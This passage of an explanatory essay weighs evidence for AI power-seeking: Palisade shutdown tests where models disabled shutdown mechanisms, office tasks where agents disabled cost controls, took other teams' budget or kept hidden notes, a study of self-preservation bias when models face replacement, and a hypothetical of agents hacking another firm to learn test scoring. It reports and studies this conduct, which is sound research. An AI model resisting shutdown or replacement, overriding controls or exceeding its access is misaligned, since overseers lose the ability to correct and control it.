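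The agent in SafeLife never pursues its random goal. An agent that did would have reason to preserve its options only until it could use them, and might then destroy the green patterns to achieve that goal. The penalty also tracks what the *agent* could achieve, so it could miss harm to things that people need and a machine doesn't, such as clean air. Turner says that his thesis offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

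### Language models and the off switch

Language models are much more capable than the agents in these games, but they are further from the ideal agent with a random utility function and perfect knowledge of its environment. Their goals come from training and from instructions in their prompts rather than from a random draw, and their knowledge of their surroundings is far from perfect.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue the subgoals on Bostrom's list, and reported that a model told to make money tried to copy itself. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko consider the 2025 paper's scenarios narrow and say it partly tests what models can do, which differs from what they tend to do when they have an ordinary alternative and instructions to use it.

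The best-known tests of shutdown come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 it gave models simple maths tasks on a computer with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism so that they could finish, and they did so often in some versions of the test. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point to a follow-up analysis that found unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of the behaviour.

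To see the problem, suppose somebody asks a model to solve ten problems and tells it after the third that the computer is about to shut down. The model has one instruction to finish and one announcement that it won't be able to. If it disables the shutdown, it may want to stay on, or it may think that finishing is what the user wants. One way to find out is to tell it that shutdown takes priority. A model that merely misunderstood should now stop interfering. A perfectly informed agent with a random utility function would never have misunderstood, and a clearer instruction would give it no new reason to obey. So the more the behaviour depends on the wording, the less it looks like the work of a fixed goal of the model's own. (A model might also comply because it recognises a test.)

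Even if unclear instructions explain all the results, the tests revealed a problem that developers need to fix, because users will keep giving unclear instructions. But it is a different problem from the one Omohundro described.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that we would need much more evidence of this kind before concluding that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult. It also argues that we can't infer that a model will resist shutdown just because staying on helps with *some* goal. A model may have the goals of finishing its maths problems and following instructions. If it is told to shut down, staying on serves the first goal but conflicts with the second, so we can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each.

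Simpler tests involve asking models what they would choose. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. In the paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper notes that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. A model can learn from its training text that characters in such stories usually want to survive.

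### Short cuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven routine office tasks on a simulated computer, aiming to avoid unclear instructions and dramatic stories. In one, the agent has to preserve a long training run that the company's cost controls are about to end. The official method is to save the results and ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the controls. In other tasks, the agent can take credits from another team's budget or keep hidden notes for future sessions.

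Each task has eight versions, which differ, for example, in whether the rules forbid the shortcut, how much is at stake and whether the official route works. Ten models did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results don't depend on what the models wrote about their reasons.

The models took the short cut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models took it in only about 2% of their runs. The rules allowed the short cut in two of the eight versions, so the overall rate includes some runs in which taking it wasn't disobedient.

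Blocking the official route had the clearest effect, raising the rate at which models took the short cut by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more of the 210 runs of that version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This roughly fits instrumental reasoning, in which a means is worth taking only if it is better than the alternatives, because the short cut was now the only way to finish. But an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken it every time. The models took it only 86 times in the whole experiment, so they didn't take it in most of those 210 runs. Some may have failed to find it, and others presumably followed the rules.

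Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental" to describe the type of action and don't claim to have found its cause. A model that takes the short cut may be planning to achieve a goal, or it may have learned in training that completing tasks earns reward. The researchers also say the behaviour need not involve a strategic plan against people.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) found a much higher rate in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model judged the same facts twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate at which a model's role, rather than the facts, determined its answer was above 40% for most models. Models would bring up the costs of switching when they were the system facing replacement,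 then dismiss those costs when they were the successor.

Using two roles makes this a better test than asking a model whether it wants to survive, because a consistent judge should give the same verdict in both. But the test still measures what models say in an assigned role, and people in the same two positions might well argue the same way.

It is also unclear whether instrumental convergence predicts this bias. Omohundro's chess robot should let a better chess player replace it, as long as the new robot has the same goal. An agent that resists replacement even when its successor would do more for its goal seems either to value survival for its own sake or to be acting out a role. Migliarini and colleagues found that the bias was weaker when they described the successor as a continuation of the model, which fits either explanation. More time to reason also weakened the bias. If the bias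 were a sound inference from the models' goals, we might have expected more reasoning to strengthen it.

### Interpreting an incident

Harm that happens outside a planned experiment can be more realistic evidence than a test, but it can be harder to tell what caused it. For example, a company might test the hacking skills of some AI agents, and the agents might break into another firm's computers to find out how the test is scored.

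These agents would be treating access to someone else's computers as a way to do well on a task. That would match Omohundro's prediction much more closely than a worrying answer on a questionnaire does.

However, the AI systems' goals would come from their training and the test, not from a random draw. Doing well on a hacking test is close to what their developers would have asked for.

Their knowledge would also be far from perfect, since they would be attacking to learn how the scoring worked. A perfectly informed agent would already know this, though it might break in for other reasons.

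It would be hard to estimate from one such incident how often agents behave like this. If the attackers had communicated, we couldn't treat them as independent cases. An investigator would also have to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote, and their written reasoning might omit some causes of their behaviour.

### The missing experiment

| Evidence | Where the goal came from | What the agent knew |
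|---|---|---|
| Maze | A random draw | Everything relevant, in the AI's case |
| SafeLife | A task, with a penalty based on a random goal | What it learned by playing |
| Language-model tests | Training and prompts | Part of its situation |

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, says that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only in settings where they currently can, such as gridworlds, and that we don't yet know whether advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. This slightly overstates what the maze experiment showed, because it measured how much power each position offers, not how hard agents try to get it.

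In simulations like the maze, researchers can isolate the effect of a random goal because they control everything else, but they can't learn how often the real world resembles the maze. SafeLife can show that the same means serve different goals, though not what an agent with a random goal would do with those means. Tests of language models can show which conditions make a model break a rule, but not what the same model would do if it knew far more. An incident can prove that something is possible outside a test, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

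None of this evidence measures how people fare when an agent with perfect knowledge optimizes a random utility function. A more direct experiment would simulate a small town whose residents have needs and can respond to the agent's actions. Researchers could draw utility functions from several probability distributions, compute the agent's best plan exactly for each function, and compare the residents' lives with and without the agent. The town would have to be very simple to make the best plan computable, and its designers would have to decide how many of its possible futures were good for the residents.
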